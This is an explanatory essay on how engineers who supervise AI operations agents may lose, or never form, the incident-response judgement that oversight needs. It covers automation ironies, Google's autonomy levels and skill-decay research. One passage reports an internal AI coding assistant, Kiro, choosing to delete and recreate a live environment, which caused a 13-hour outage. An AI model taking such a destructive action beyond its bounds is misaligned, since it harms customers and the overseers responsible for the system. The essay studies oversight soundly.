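# Skill loss and the growth of judgement among engineers who supervise autonomous systems

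## The question, and how automated operations work

Large online services fail regularly, mostly in small ways. Site reliability engineering (SRE), which began at Google more than two decades ago, is the discipline of keeping such services running. An incident is an unplanned service failure or degradation that needs a response. Engineers take turns being on call, which means they are responsible for responding to incidents at any hour.

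Companies now hand part of this duty to operations agents, which are AI systems that investigate incidents and propose or carry out repairs. The engineers do less repairing and spend more time on policy, the rules that set an agent's goals, what it may do alone, and when it must ask a person. Writing those rules takes judgement, which here means the ability to choose well when no written rule settles the case, including deciding when to distrust the automation.

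*Cloud Engineer’s Log, Stardate 2031*, a blog post from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, is written as an engineer's diary entry for 3 April 2031. The post has no date or named author, but AWS had put it online by 21 March 2026. Its narrator wonders whether junior engineers who rarely debug an outage by hand can still develop the judgement to set good policy for agents. The team in the story relies on simulation, analysis of reasoning traces (stored records of an agent's stated hypotheses, evidence, tool calls and choices) and supervised rotations, in which a learner does the work by hand while an experienced engineer watches and can step in. The narrator says of this approach, "I’m not confident it fully replaces learning in the trenches."

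The events in the post are fictional. A closing note says that the post is a thought exercise and not a prediction, but that the trajectory is real, and it directs readers to AWS's own agent products. The three-part answer is therefore a proposal that the story doesn't test, from a company with a commercial interest in it. The post still states the problem well, partly because the narrator half admits a difficulty. The hardest skill in the new job, according to the narrator, is deciding whether to step in when an agent seems to be going wrong or let it recover by itself. The narrator attributes this skill to pattern recognition built from experience, the same intuition that senior engineers have. But those engineers developed it over decades of fixing things by hand, which the juniors will not do.

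### One incident, handled twice

The narrator's first overnight incident is an example. At 1:17 in the morning, a payment system slows down because of a misconfigured database connection pool, the limited set of open database connections that many requests share. The fault has been getting worse for two days. Agents handle it in the story, but this section first illustrates how a person would.

Monitoring software detects that payments are taking too long and sends an alert that wakes the engineer on call. She has to work out how many customers are affected and what might be wrong. *AI in SRE*, a white paper on Google's operations by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes this stage as a "scavenger hunt" through scattered dashboards, with the engineer matching measurements and logs by hand under time pressure. She suspects a recent software release, finds none that fits, checks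 the network, and eventually sees requests queueing for database connections. Before repairing anything, she sends the traffic to a healthier group of servers. This step is the mitigation, and time to mitigate is measured from the start or detection of an incident until it stops affecting users. She then fixes the connection pool. Some days later the team holds a postmortem, a review that records the timeline, the impact, the cause and the changes to make.

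When an operations agent handles an incident, the stages are the same, but the agent does work that engineers used to do. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe two systems at Google. AI Alert intercepts an alert before a person sees it and spends about two minutes collecting recent changes, related anomalies and similar past incidents. It has read-only access. AI Operator, the agent that acts as first responder, runs several investigations in parallel, forms and tests hypotheses about the cause, and picks a mitigation. Examples of how human experts investigated similar incidents guide its reasoning.

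AI Operator requests repairs through a separate control system, which tests the action without carrying it out (a dry run), checks that it concerns an open incident, and looks for conflicting actions already under way. After the repair, AI Operator waits for a set period and starts a new investigation if the alert persists. If it cannot find the cause, or the case lies outside its safe limits, it escalates to the engineer on call and posts its whole investigation history so that the engineer does not have to start from scratch. Google stores every trace, and a second language model compares the agent's actions with what human experts consider the right response and files bugs for the agent's mistakes.

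The engineer can comment on any step or redirect the agent, and an emergency control lets her pause all agent actions at once. But she did not do the searching herself, or follow the wrong leads about the release and the network.

In Google's controlled comparisons, suggesting a likely cause to the engineer cut mean time to mitigate by 10%. Dashboards that AI assembles for each incident cut it by roughly 44% for the incidents they support. Both figures are for tools that help a person investigate. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that AI Operator itself has handled thousands of incidents, but they give no comparable time saving for it. They also do not define when time to mitigate starts, though one passage suggests it starts at detection.

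### How much an agent may do alone

Google grades its systems by which parts of this sequence software performs without a person. The scale runs from L0 to L4.

| Level | Monitoring | Investigation | Approving the repair | Carrying it out | Directing a multi-step response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Software | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| L1, assisted | Software | Software | Human | Human | Human |
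| L2, partial autonomy | Software | Software | Human | Software | Human |
| L3, high autonomy | Software | Software | Software | Software | Human |
| L4, full autonomy | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software |

(Papapanagiotou and colleagues are not quite consistent about L0: their table gives monitoring to software, as here, while their text has humans doing everything.)

The step from L2 to L3 matters most for the engineer because it removes the need for her approval. Google permits L3 only for specific, well-bounded scenarios, after the agent has consistently succeeded on past incidents whose correct handling human experts have verified. At L4 the agent would also handle incidents that no simple playbook covers, trying one remedy after another and undoing any that make things worse. AI Operator currently works at L2 for critical operations, where an engineer must accept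 its suggestion, and at L3 for minor incidents, which it resolves alone. The control system can also immediately demote a request from L3 to L2 if the risk looks high.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it counterproductive to "artificially preserve unscalable manual intervention skills" and want engineers to become architects who define guardrails and curate the verified data. The fictional AWS narrator disagrees and has the team run compulsory monthly exercises without agents. Google's agents learn from the recorded steps of human responders, and its tests depend on people who can tell a correct repair from one that only looks correct. But the white paper does not explain where the next generation of these people will come from.

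Poorly set permissions can let an automated tool cause a long outage. Jacobs reports in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* that in mid-December 2025 AWS engineers let Kiro, an internal AI coding assistant, change a live system without human intervention. According to four people familiar with the matter, Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment of a service that shows customers their costs, and the interruption lasted 13 hours in parts of mainland China. Amazon denied that AI was at fault and blamed access controls that gave the engineer involved broader permissions than expected. Even by Amazon's account, someone had failed to decide in advance what the tool could access. Amazon later made peer review mandatory and added staff training.

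Most organisations still keep a person in the process, though fewer than before. TechTarget's *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma* reports a May 2026 survey by Bob Laliberte of the analyst firm TheCube Research, who asked 330 IT professionals about AI in networking decisions. He found that 28.5% let AI act autonomously, up from about 20% in his earlier surveys. Another 60% had AI recommend a repair that a person then triggered, which is close to Google's L2. The biggest barrier to autonomous action, according to 59.7%, was trust or the time needed to validate the technology. In a separate May survey by the research firm Omdia, 81% of 400 IT and cybersecurity professionals in North America named IT operations as an area where they were using, piloting or planning to use agents. Because that figure combines plans with use, it shows interest more than practice. Laliberte's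 survey is more informative, but it covers only networking.

The hands-on work hasn't disappeared either. NeuBird, a vendor in this market, surveyed more than 1,000 operations professionals for a 2026 report and found that engineering teams still spend around 40% of their time on incident management. NeuBird has a commercial interest in a high figure, but if the figure is even roughly right, most juniors in 2026 still get plenty of practice, and the AWS question is about where the trend leads.

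### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this worry four decades before the agents existed, writing about industrial process plants with some examples from aircraft flight decks. She argued that designers may regard the human operator as unreliable and so automate as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which can be an arbitrary collection. The main ones are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

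Taking over requires two kinds of skill, one of which is manual. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and leaves the output swinging around the target. This skill deteriorates without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has been monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Operators also tend to have to take over when something has already gone wrong, when they need more skill than usual.

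Bainbridge's argument about cognitive skill applies to software engineers, though not much of her argument about manual control does, since they do not operate valves by hand. She argued that operators can invent a strategy for an unusual situation only if they know the process well enough. People retrieve such knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they build it only by using it and getting feedback on whether it worked. They mostly do not retain classroom theory without practical exercises. Her most relevant point for the AWS question is that automated plants monitored by former manual operators are "riding on their skills", which later generations cannot be expected to have. She presented this as "some concern" and cited no study for it, but it was a plausible forecast given her account of how the knowledge forms.

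Bainbridge also noticed that operators keep a running picture of the plant in their heads. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build it. Someone who takes over abruptly has no such picture and must act on minimal information. The investigation history that AI Operator gives the engineer on call is meant to address this problem, and probably helps. But the picture Bainbridge described contained the results of the operators' own predictions and decisions, and reading somebody else's may not produce the same understanding. She also wondered how much operators would learn about a process from displays so good that they no longer had to think.

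She thought monitoring was no easier. After about half an hour, people can no longer keep up effective visual attention to a source of information on which very little happens. They also cannot check a fast computer's decisions in real time, so they can only judge whether those decisions seem acceptable. If the computer is there because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear on what basis people would judge its decisions. An engineer who approves an agent's repairs at L2 is in much the same position.

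Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that suggestion was "laughable", giving them a simulator. A very primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process. Practising fast, accurate reactions takes a high-fidelity simulator, and learning to spot faults that appear as changes over time takes a dynamic one. Simulator training depends on transfer, the degree to which practice in one setting improves performance in another. Bainbridge recognised that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than rehearsed responses to particular failures. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. Her "final irony" was that the most successful automation, which seldom needs a person to step in, may need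 the greatest investment in training people.

Simulation and supervised rotations are modern versions of Bainbridge's proposals. Her paper also contains a weaker precedent for studying reasoning traces. She held that if people must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should decide by methods and at a pace they can follow, so that someone who disagrees can trace back through the sequence. She was giving advice about supervision and did not claim that anyone would learn the job this way. More training does not necessarily solve the problem. In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) describe an irony as a solution that makes the problem worse, and they apply the idea to training and procedures as well as to automation.

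### Deskilling and never-skilling

Bainbridge's argument involves two kinds of failure. Deskilling is the loss, through disuse, of a skill a person once had. Never-skilling is the failure to form a skill because automation did the work through which the person would have learned it. Both terms are used in medical education, where Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, define them similarly and add mis-skilling, the acquisition of a flawed competence that passes for real learning. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires, and that some users may never develop the foundations at all. Theirs is a position paper, and the evidence for each claim needs separate treatment.

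The AWS narrator also separates the two problems, though without using the terms. The monthly exercises are for engineers who are out of practice, while simulation, trace analysis and supervised rotations are for juniors who have had little practice. A drill that refreshes an old skill may do little for someone who never learned it. Never having learned a skill is also harder to detect than losing one. A team can compare a veteran's performance with her record from before the agents arrived, but a junior who started after them has no such record, and her work may look fine until an agent escalates an incident it could not solve.

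## What routine incidents teach, and what is left when agents handle them

What a junior engineer misses when agents take over depends on what engineers used to learn from ordinary incidents. The best descriptions of this learning come from practitioners, and there are few experiments to check them against.

Routine incidents teach engineers, in part, a mental model of how the system's parts affect one another, which they can use to predict what will happen next. Great Circle, an incident management consultancy, says this model includes the chains of dependency between services, the ways they fail, and what "healthy" looks like. Engineers build it as a side effect of deploying, tuning and repairing things, mostly without noticing that they are learning.

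Engineers also learn base rates, or how often each kind of cause occurs. Chawla (2026), who led platform teams at the software company Confluent, recalls in *Your AI SRE needs better observability, not bigger models* that most incidents there ended with one of three crude repairs: undoing a bad change, restarting an unhealthy component, or adding capacity. Applying the repair usually took minutes, and the hard part was working out which one was needed.

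Some signals are misleading, and engineers tend to learn which ones by being fooled. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk published in August 2026, Palcuie gives an example from his job at Anthropic, where he keeps the company's AI model Claude running. Claude's servers cache intermediate results so that they don't have to reprocess the whole prompt for every new piece of text. If the cache fails, they must reprocess many prompts at once, and the graph shows requests roughly doubling just as errors appear. This looks like a surge in demand that requires more servers, but the solution is to repair the cache. Palcuie thinks a new colleague would immediately accept that demand had surged, but he has seen the same outage too many times in the past year to believe it.

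An engineer also needs to know what to check first. A drop in availability might come from a capacity shortage, a fraud attack, a bad deployment or a badly tuned alarm, and the evidence for each is in a different place. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), written for the team behind Amazon's Kiro assistant, describes good triage as picking the few most useful questions from hundreds, since each answer affects what to look up next. Software now does some of this ordering too. Atlassian's system ranks hypotheses about where a failure began and how it spread, according to InfoQ's *Atlassian Automates Root Cause Analysis by Correlating Metrics, Logs and Traces* (2026).

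### Recognition-primed decisions

The psychologist Gary Klein has a well-known account of how people use this kind of knowledge under time pressure. In 1986 he and two colleagues studied the commanders of firefighting companies, expecting them to choose between two options. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the commanders usually generated only one. A commander recognised the situation as similar to ones he had met before, which brought a plausible action to mind. He then imagined carrying it out. If it seemed likely to work, he did it. If it had a flaw, he modified it, and if he couldn't easily fix the flaw, he moved on to the next most plausible action. Klein calls this a recognition-primed decision.

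The slow payment system from the AWS story shows how this might work on call. An engineer who has dealt with exhausted connection pools before sees requests queueing for the database and thinks of moving traffic to a healthier group of servers. Before she does it, she imagines the result and realises that the move could bring those servers down too if they are already close to full, so she moves only some of the traffic. She needs past cases to come up with the idea and a mental model of the system to check it, and a beginner with the same written instructions may have neither.

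Kahneman and Klein say that researchers have replicated the model in system design, military command and the management of offshore oil installations. On-call software work isn't on their list, although it has the same time pressure and incomplete information.

### Whether on-call experience earns trust

Experience does not always produce good intuition. Kahneman, who spent much of his career documenting expert error, and Klein, who documented expert success, agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. There must be stable relationships between the cues a person can see and what happens next, and the person must have had prolonged practice with rapid, clear feedback. An expert's confidence is not a reliable sign that the intuition is right.

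On-call work has a fair amount of regularity. Failures leave evidence in logs and measurements, and many of them recur. Somarouthu's team keeps 107 playbooks, each written for one situation, which suggests that the same situations come back. But the system also keeps changing. Vanessa Huerta Granda, a resilience engineering manager, warns in the abstract for *It's Never the Thing That Broke* (QCon San Francisco, 2026) that by the time a team has investigated an incident and acted on what it learned, the system may already have changed. Old base rates can mislead too. Papapanagiotou and colleagues note that when dozens of AI-generated changes arrive in quick succession, returning to the last good version may also remove bug fixes and security patches made since. This makes undoing the latest change, one of Chawla's three standard repairs, riskier.

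Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, say that experience builds expertise only if it provides immediate, accurate feedback. Incidents give engineers good feedback on some parts of the job and poor feedback on others. An engineer who moves traffic can see within minutes whether the errors stop, but she may not learn what caused them until the postmortem days later, and the postmortem can be wrong.

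People can even learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein call settings where this happens "wicked environments", a term from the psychologist Robin Hogarth. Their example is a physician in the early 20th century who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He confirmed his hunches by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease. An engineer who responds to Palcuie's cache failure by adding servers could be misled in a milder way. If the extra servers absorbed the recomputed prompts, the errors would fall and she would conclude that a lack of capacity had caused them.

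So engineers probably become better at mitigating incidents than at explaining them. Kahneman and Klein call this pattern fractionated expertise, where professionals have real skill in some of their tasks and little in others, and they think it is the norm. The veterans' intuition, which the AWS narrator wants juniors to acquire, therefore deserves more trust in some decisions than in others.

The first incidents that agents take over will tend to be the easiest to learn from, which complicates training. Kahneman and Klein's requirements for replacing a person with an algorithm include a body of similar cases, a reliable measure of success, and a low chance that changing conditions will make the algorithm obsolete. Routine incidents come closest to meeting these requirements, and they also give beginners the clearest feedback.

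### How much practice remains

An example with invented numbers shows how engineers can lose practice when agents handle most incidents. Suppose an engineer used to handle 60 incidents a year and agents now resolve 95% of them, leaving her 3. If the incidents that reach her arrive independently at a constant average rate (a Poisson process), the chance of seeing none in a period is *e*^(−*m*), where *m* is the expected number for that period. For a quarter, *m* is 0.75, so she has about a 47% chance of handling no incidents in those three months.

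Suppose there are ten equally common types of fault. She meets each type 0.3 times a year on average, so the chance that she meets a given type at least once in a year is 1 − *e*^(−0.3), or about 26%. She can therefore expect to meet about 2.6 of the ten types each year.

| Share agents resolve | Incidents left per year | Chance of none in a quarter | Fault types met in a year | Fault types met at least twice |
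|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | almost 0 | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| 50% | 30 | under 0.1% | 9.5 | 8.0 |
| 80% | 12 | 5% | 7.0 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 3 | 47% | 2.6 | 0.4 |

The last column matters most for recognition, because an engineer can only recognise something she has met before. At 95% she will usually go a year without seeing any type of fault twice. On average she will wait more than three years to see a particular type, compared with two months before the agents arrived.

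Most of the loss comes late, as the agents get better. When agents resolve half the incidents, the engineer still meets nearly every type of fault, so a team at that stage could reasonably conclude that automation does not harm learning.

Several of these assumptions may be wrong. If the ten types were not equally common, she would meet fewer of them. The starting figure of 60 incidents a year may be too high. The game publisher Krafton recorded only 107 across the whole company in 2024, according to TechTarget's *Datadog shops*, although companies differ in what they count as an incident. If few engineers ever had 60 incidents a year, they must have built their skill from fewer cases, or from smaller problems that nobody recorded as incidents.

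The total number of incidents could also rise. InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response*, which reports a discussion organised by the simulation company Uptime Labs, points out that this number depends on how many changes engineers make and how likely each one is to cause a failure. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say organisations are aiming for up to four times the coding productivity. If incidents also rose fourfold, from 60 to 240, agents that resolved 95% of them would leave her 12, as many as if they had resolved 80% of the original 60. That would restore much of the variety, though probably no one would welcome the extra incidents.

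People also learn from incidents they didn't handle. Kahneman and Klein credit fireground commanders with "both real and virtual experience", including fires they imagined over years of thinking and talking about the job. An engineer in a team of ten could follow all thirty incidents that the agents leave to people. Postmortems have helped with this kind of learning, and Palcuie used to have less experienced engineers write them to learn how the system worked. He now gives the incident's chat messages and meeting transcript to Claude, which drafts most of the document. Everyone hated the chore, he says, but it made somebody reconstruct what had happened.

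### The incidents left over

The 3 remaining incidents would not be a random sample of the original 60, though the table doesn't reflect this. Google says it wants agents to resolve routine, predictable incidents so that engineers can concentrate on novel and complex ones. The Uptime Labs discussion calls the result the Leftover Principle, meaning that people get the unusual and ambiguous problems that automation couldn't solve. If agents reliably handled eight of the ten fault types, she would see only the other two, however many incidents reached her.

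Great Circle describes this effect in an older kind of automation, auto-scaling software, which adds servers when demand rises. It works so well that engineers stop thinking about it. Then one day it starts so many new servers that their connection requests overwhelm the database. The new servers time out before they are ready, the auto-scaler tries again, and the cycle repeats. Whoever responds has to understand scaling behaviour that nobody has dealt with day to day for years.

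The responder also arrives after the agent has done much of the investigation. The history that Google's AI Operator posts can help her catch up on the incident, but it helps less with understanding the system. If her own knowledge of the system is six months old, she may not notice what is odd about the evidence. Great Circle argues that she might have spotted a discrepancy if she had been troubleshooting the same service the week before. This also complicates the idea that she can save her attention for the hard cases. Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to recognise that a situation is abnormal as a mark of real expertise, and it depends on knowing what normal looks like.

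Hard incidents can teach a great deal. Palcuie spent his first three months at Anthropic as the only person on call for the systems that serve Claude, and he describes this as a fast and effective, though very stressful, way to learn. But he had already worked on an escalation team at Google that handled especially bad outages. A junior who starts with the hardest cases has no such background, and Palcuie worries that juniors who never train on the easier incidents will misjudge how to respond to a big one.

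He is also unsure how much an engineer learns by approving a fix. He asks "what did you learn?" when Claude finds the error, suggests undoing a change, and the engineer approves it. She gains something from seeing the cause and the repair together. But she didn't have to choose between explanations, so the successful repair is little evidence of whether she would have chosen correctly.

### How agents perform in live incidents

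Companies accept these risks because the tools save time. In an A/B test at Google, suggesting a likely cause reduced mean time to mitigate by 10%. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report a 44% reduction from dashboards but do not explain how they measured it. The dashboards run more than a hundred automated checks built by product teams, so they presumably help with failures that somebody already knew how to check for, and the 44% may be weak evidence about unfamiliar ones.

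Most accounts of agents investigating incidents on their own come from companies that sell the agents. Somarouthu describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when responses from an AI model were stalling partway through. An agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, and the engineer on call only had to read it and decide what to do. But the diagnosis left two possible causes, a bug in production or a scaling problem, and a person had to choose between them.

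Anthropic's *Claude on call* reports that Claude produced its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident was opened. The incidents were failures in the company's systems for building and testing code, where mistakes presumably do less harm than in a service customers are using. Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses* reports that the company's assistant found a root cause 3.5 times faster, but in a single incident.

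Palcuie is more useful because he separates gathering evidence from interpreting it. He considers Claude superhuman at gathering evidence. On New Year's Eve he asked it about a series of server errors, and it traced them to requests containing exactly 22 images, sent by about 200 accounts. It then found roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same way, most of them dormant, and concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie says he would have looked only at the errors and filed a bug. The pattern he had learned from experience was too narrow for this case. In another incident, a colleague with two or three months on the team and no on-call training used Claude to find the cause of a crash while Palcuie was still reading the logs by hand.

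A beginner with an agent can therefore outperform a veteran at searching, so it may not matter much if engineers lose that part of the skill. Losing the ability to interpret evidence may matter more, because Claude still makes mistakes there. It repeatedly blamed the cache failure on capacity, even though Palcuie had corrected it six or seven times. He says written instructions fix that case, but Claude still confuses correlation with causation in others. He finds the same weakness in the postmortems it drafts. They settle on a single root cause when there are usually several contributing factors, and they lack unwritten knowledge, such as why nobody tested the backup database. If nobody corrects these drafts, the errors can enter the records that people and agents later rely on.

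Other practitioners report similar limits. Chawla says that engineers at ClickHouse tested whether AI models could find root causes from real monitoring data, and that even GPT-5 couldn't do so reliably. He blames missing context more than the models, but ClickHouse has a commercial interest in that explanation because he recommends its database for storing the context. GPT-5 is now an old model, and Palcuie's examples go back to December 2025, so current agents may well do better. In June 2026, Junghun Kim, an engineer at Krafton, cited wrong judgements by AI as his reason for keeping human responders in charge.

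These mistakes are a problem even when a person makes the final decision. InfoQ reports research, discussed by J. Paul Reed, in which people performed substantially better than they did alone when the AI's diagnosis was correct, and significantly worse when it was incorrect. An engineer benefits from the tool only to the extent that she can tell correct diagnoses from incorrect ones, which requires some of the knowledge she would have gained by investigating herself.

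### Kalache's prediction

In *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, Kalache (2026) predicts that AI will reduce the average resolution time for most incidents, but that the time for complex incidents will "shoot up" because responders will have lost touch with their systems. He argues that routine incidents are how responders safely develop an intuition for the way their systems behave and fail. Kalache works for Rootly, which has partnered with Uptime Labs on incident simulations, so his employer would benefit if companies believed him. That is a reason to look for independent data, but there isn't much.

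An overall average can't test the forecast, because it can fall even when complex incidents take longer. Suppose, again with partly invented numbers, that 57 of 60 incidents are routine and take 30 minutes each, while 3 are complex. Snowflake's *AI SRE Done Right* (2026) gives a rough baseline for complex incidents, drawn from the company's customers, of 145 minutes, with 10 to detect, 120 to investigate and 15 to repair. The average across all 60 is then about 36 minutes. If agents cut routine incidents to 5 minutes and the complex ones take twice as long as before, the average falls to about 19 minutes, which would look like a large improvement to a manager watching it.

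Krafton's mean time to repair fell from 53.5 minutes to 10.3 between 2024 and the first part of 2026, which is consistent with Kalache's forecast for the average. But TechTarget doesn't separate routine incidents from complex ones, and Kim credited the company's incident platform, "not some sort of AI magic". Google's published figures don't separate them either. Snowflake's baseline could be a starting point for a comparison, but it comes from a vendor and covers only one point in time.

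Even a rise in the time taken to resolve complex incidents wouldn't prove that engineers had lost skill. If a company classes incidents as complex when its agents fail to solve them, every improvement in the agents removes the easiest cases from that group and raises the average time, even if the engineers are as good as ever. A fair test would classify incidents by features that don't depend on the agent, such as how many services they affect and whether the fault has occurred before, and compare similar incidents from before and after the agents arrived. It would also need to record how recently each responder had worked on the system by hand, because Kalache proposes a lack of recent practice as the cause of skill loss.

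## How experienced engineers lose skills they do not use

Kalache's prediction assumes that engineers who stop handling incidents get worse at it. Psychologists have studied this kind of loss, which they call skill decay, for more than a century. They usually train people on a task, wait, and test them again. The tasks have included typing, flying on instruments and taking apart a machine gun, so the results don't establish how fast debugging skill fades. But they do give a rough rate for other skills and some idea of what people lose first.

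### How fast skills fade

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 178 results from studies of this kind, with 8,719 participants in total. They measured the loss as a standardised difference, *d*:

*d* = (average score after the gap − average score straight after training) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. If scores are normally distributed, a *d* of −1 means the average person after the gap did about as well as someone at the 16th percentile straight after training.

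| Time without practice | Results combined | Average *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 day | 3 | 0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| Over 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

The table shows a smaller loss after one to three months than after a week, although we would expect people to forget more over time. This is probably because each row combines different studies of different tasks, 88% of them in laboratories. The table is still good evidence that people lose a lot of skill without practice, but it doesn't reliably show how quickly they lose it.

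The figure in the last row is uncertain because it comes from only three results and the abstract gives a different one, −1.4. A *d* of −1.4 means that after more than a year the average participant scored lower than about 92% of the people who had just finished training. Arthur and colleagues write instead that the average participant was performing at less than 92% of the earlier level, which makes the loss sound milder than it was.

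*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) pooled 1,344 results from 457 reports to estimate how much skill people lose for each month without use. Performance fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month when the test measured accuracy, and by 0.06 when it measured speed or a mixture of the two. People had lost half of what they gained in training after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for mixed measures. All the skills had a physical component, as surgery and sport do.

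Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, the dissertation behind this analysis, gives the total loss to expect after longer periods:

| Months of little or no use | Accuracy | Speed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.48 | −0.33 | −0.77 |
| 6 | −0.72 | −0.52 | −0.96 |
| 12 | −1.18 | −0.90 | −1.33 |
| 24 | −2.12 | −1.66 | −2.07 |

Tatel calculates that someone who was at the 90th percentile straight after training and then loses one standard deviation falls to about the 61st percentile of that original group. Accuracy declines by that much in between 9 and 12 months.

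These are averages over very different skills. The length of the gap explained only about 14% of the variation between studies in accuracy, so how long an engineer has been away is a weak predictor of how much she has lost. Encouragingly, Tatel also found that accuracy declined more slowly on real-world tasks than on laboratory ones, and more slowly when people had occasional chances to perform the task. The three incidents a year that agents left to the engineer in the earlier example might therefore slow her loss of skill, though nobody has tested whether three is enough.

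### What fades first

Tatel also repeated Arthur and colleagues' 1998 analysis with studies from the same period, but included only procedural skills, meaning learned actions that a person has to carry out physically, not just recite. In the first week, accuracy fell by 0.13 standard deviations, compared with a loss of 1.01 across all tasks in the 1998 analysis. Tatel concludes that Arthur and colleagues would probably have found smaller early losses if they had left out skills that also depend on factual knowledge.

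One reading is that people forget facts about a task before they lose the ability to do it. For an engineer, those facts might include the name of a dashboard, the exact command for moving traffic, or which service calls which. If engineers forget these first, the early loss may not matter much, because an agent or a written playbook can supply them in seconds.

More worryingly, studies have found that mental skills decay more than physical ones. Arthur and colleagues reported an average *d* of −1.15 for cognitive tasks, which involve problem solving and decisions, and −0.75 for physical tasks. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a separate meta-analysis, also links greater cognitive demands to greater decay. Debugging is almost entirely cognitive, so the monthly rates in the newest analysis may understate how fast debugging skill decays, because they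 come from skills with a physical component.

These estimates of skill loss could also be too high. Arthur and colleagues left out every study in which people mentally rehearsed the task during the gap, because they counted rehearsal as practice. They also cite earlier work showing that mental practice helps people retain cognitive skills more than physical ones. An engineer rehearses when she reads an agent's investigation and asks herself what she would have checked next, but not when she approves the repair without reading the investigation. Two engineers who approve the same number of repairs could therefore lose skill at quite different rates.

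Accuracy also seems to decline more than speed. In the 1998 analysis, the loss was −1.00 on tasks scored for accuracy and −0.32 on those scored for speed. The gap is narrower in the newer data, and Tatel found no statistically significant difference between the monthly rates. But if the pattern holds for incidents, an engineer who is out of practice may work at nearly her old pace and make more mistakes. A manager who tracks only her response time to alerts could miss the problem.

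Arthur and colleagues found the largest difference between familiar and unfamiliar test conditions. The average *d* was −0.94 when people returned to the same place and followed the same procedure as in training, and −2.07 when something had changed, although only four results fall in the second group. An engineer who takes over from an agent after several months is usually in the second situation, because the system keeps changing. Outdated knowledge is a separate problem from forgetting, and studies of skill decay don't measure it, because people in them normally return to the task they learned.

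### Why relearning is quicker

People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, and some of Arthur and colleagues' results suggest why. Someone who can't retrieve knowledge in a test after a gap hasn't necessarily lost it. People did slightly better on tests where they had to recognise the right answer (−0.85) than on tests where they had to recall it (−0.96), and much better in familiar conditions. Both results fit the idea that some of the knowledge is still there and needs a cue. An engineer who sees a familiar error message may remember the rest of the diagnosis, which takes less time than learning it again.

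This is reassuring for a company that can give people a week to get back into practice, but less so for on-call work. Tatel warns that researchers need to separate what people have retained from what they relearn during the test, since their scores can improve from one attempt to the next. In a real incident, the first attempt affects customers. Suppose an engineer needs three incidents to regain her old skill. If she handles three a year, she spends most of the year doing so, and by the third she may have forgotten some of what she relearned in the first.

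Tatel cites military research in which soldiers forgot the procedures for operating a tank's gun or missile launcher, and simple refresher exercises often failed to restore that knowledge.

### Airline pilots in a simulator

In most of these studies, people stopped doing the task altogether. Engineers who supervise agents keep working, but they watch software do what they used to do, as airline pilots have for decades.

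In an earlier experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising abnormal situations. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) examined whether years of supervising automation had the same effect.

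Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots, seven captains and nine first officers, took part in the study. They had an average of 17,844 flying hours, and each spent about five hours in a full flight simulator at a NASA research centre. The copilot, who was working for the experimenters, carried out routine tasks on request but didn't point out problems or suggest solutions.

To test manual control, Casner and colleagues had the pilots fly with three levels of automation. In the first, the autopilot flew. In the second, the pilot moved the controls but followed a flight director, a display that shows which movements to make, while software managed engine power. In the third, the pilot flew by the basic instruments, without the autopilot or flight director. The experimenters counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed, more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude,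 or well off course.

The pilots' manual skills were mostly intact. The level of automation did not significantly affect their errors during arrival and approach, but it did during a missed approach, when a pilot breaks off a landing and climbs away. In that phase, pilots missed 12 of 32 speed targets when they followed the flight director and 2 of 32 without it. Casner and colleagues saw a similar, though not significant, pattern of missed speeds during arrival. They suspected that pilots did not fully understand the engine-power software when they used it without the autopilot. People may find partial automation harder to work with than none.

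For the cognitive tests, the pilots had to navigate by radio beacon, without the flight management computer that normally stores and follows the whole route. This meant keeping track of the aircraft's position and resetting the equipment at each waypoint. All 16 had practised this a good deal in their first training, but none still practised it. All but one could tune in a beacon correctly. But on 5 of 32 altitude assignments they strayed more than 300 feet, and these errors averaged 4,686 feet. When the same pilots flew by hand along a route stored in the computer, their altitude errors averaged less than 1,000 feet.

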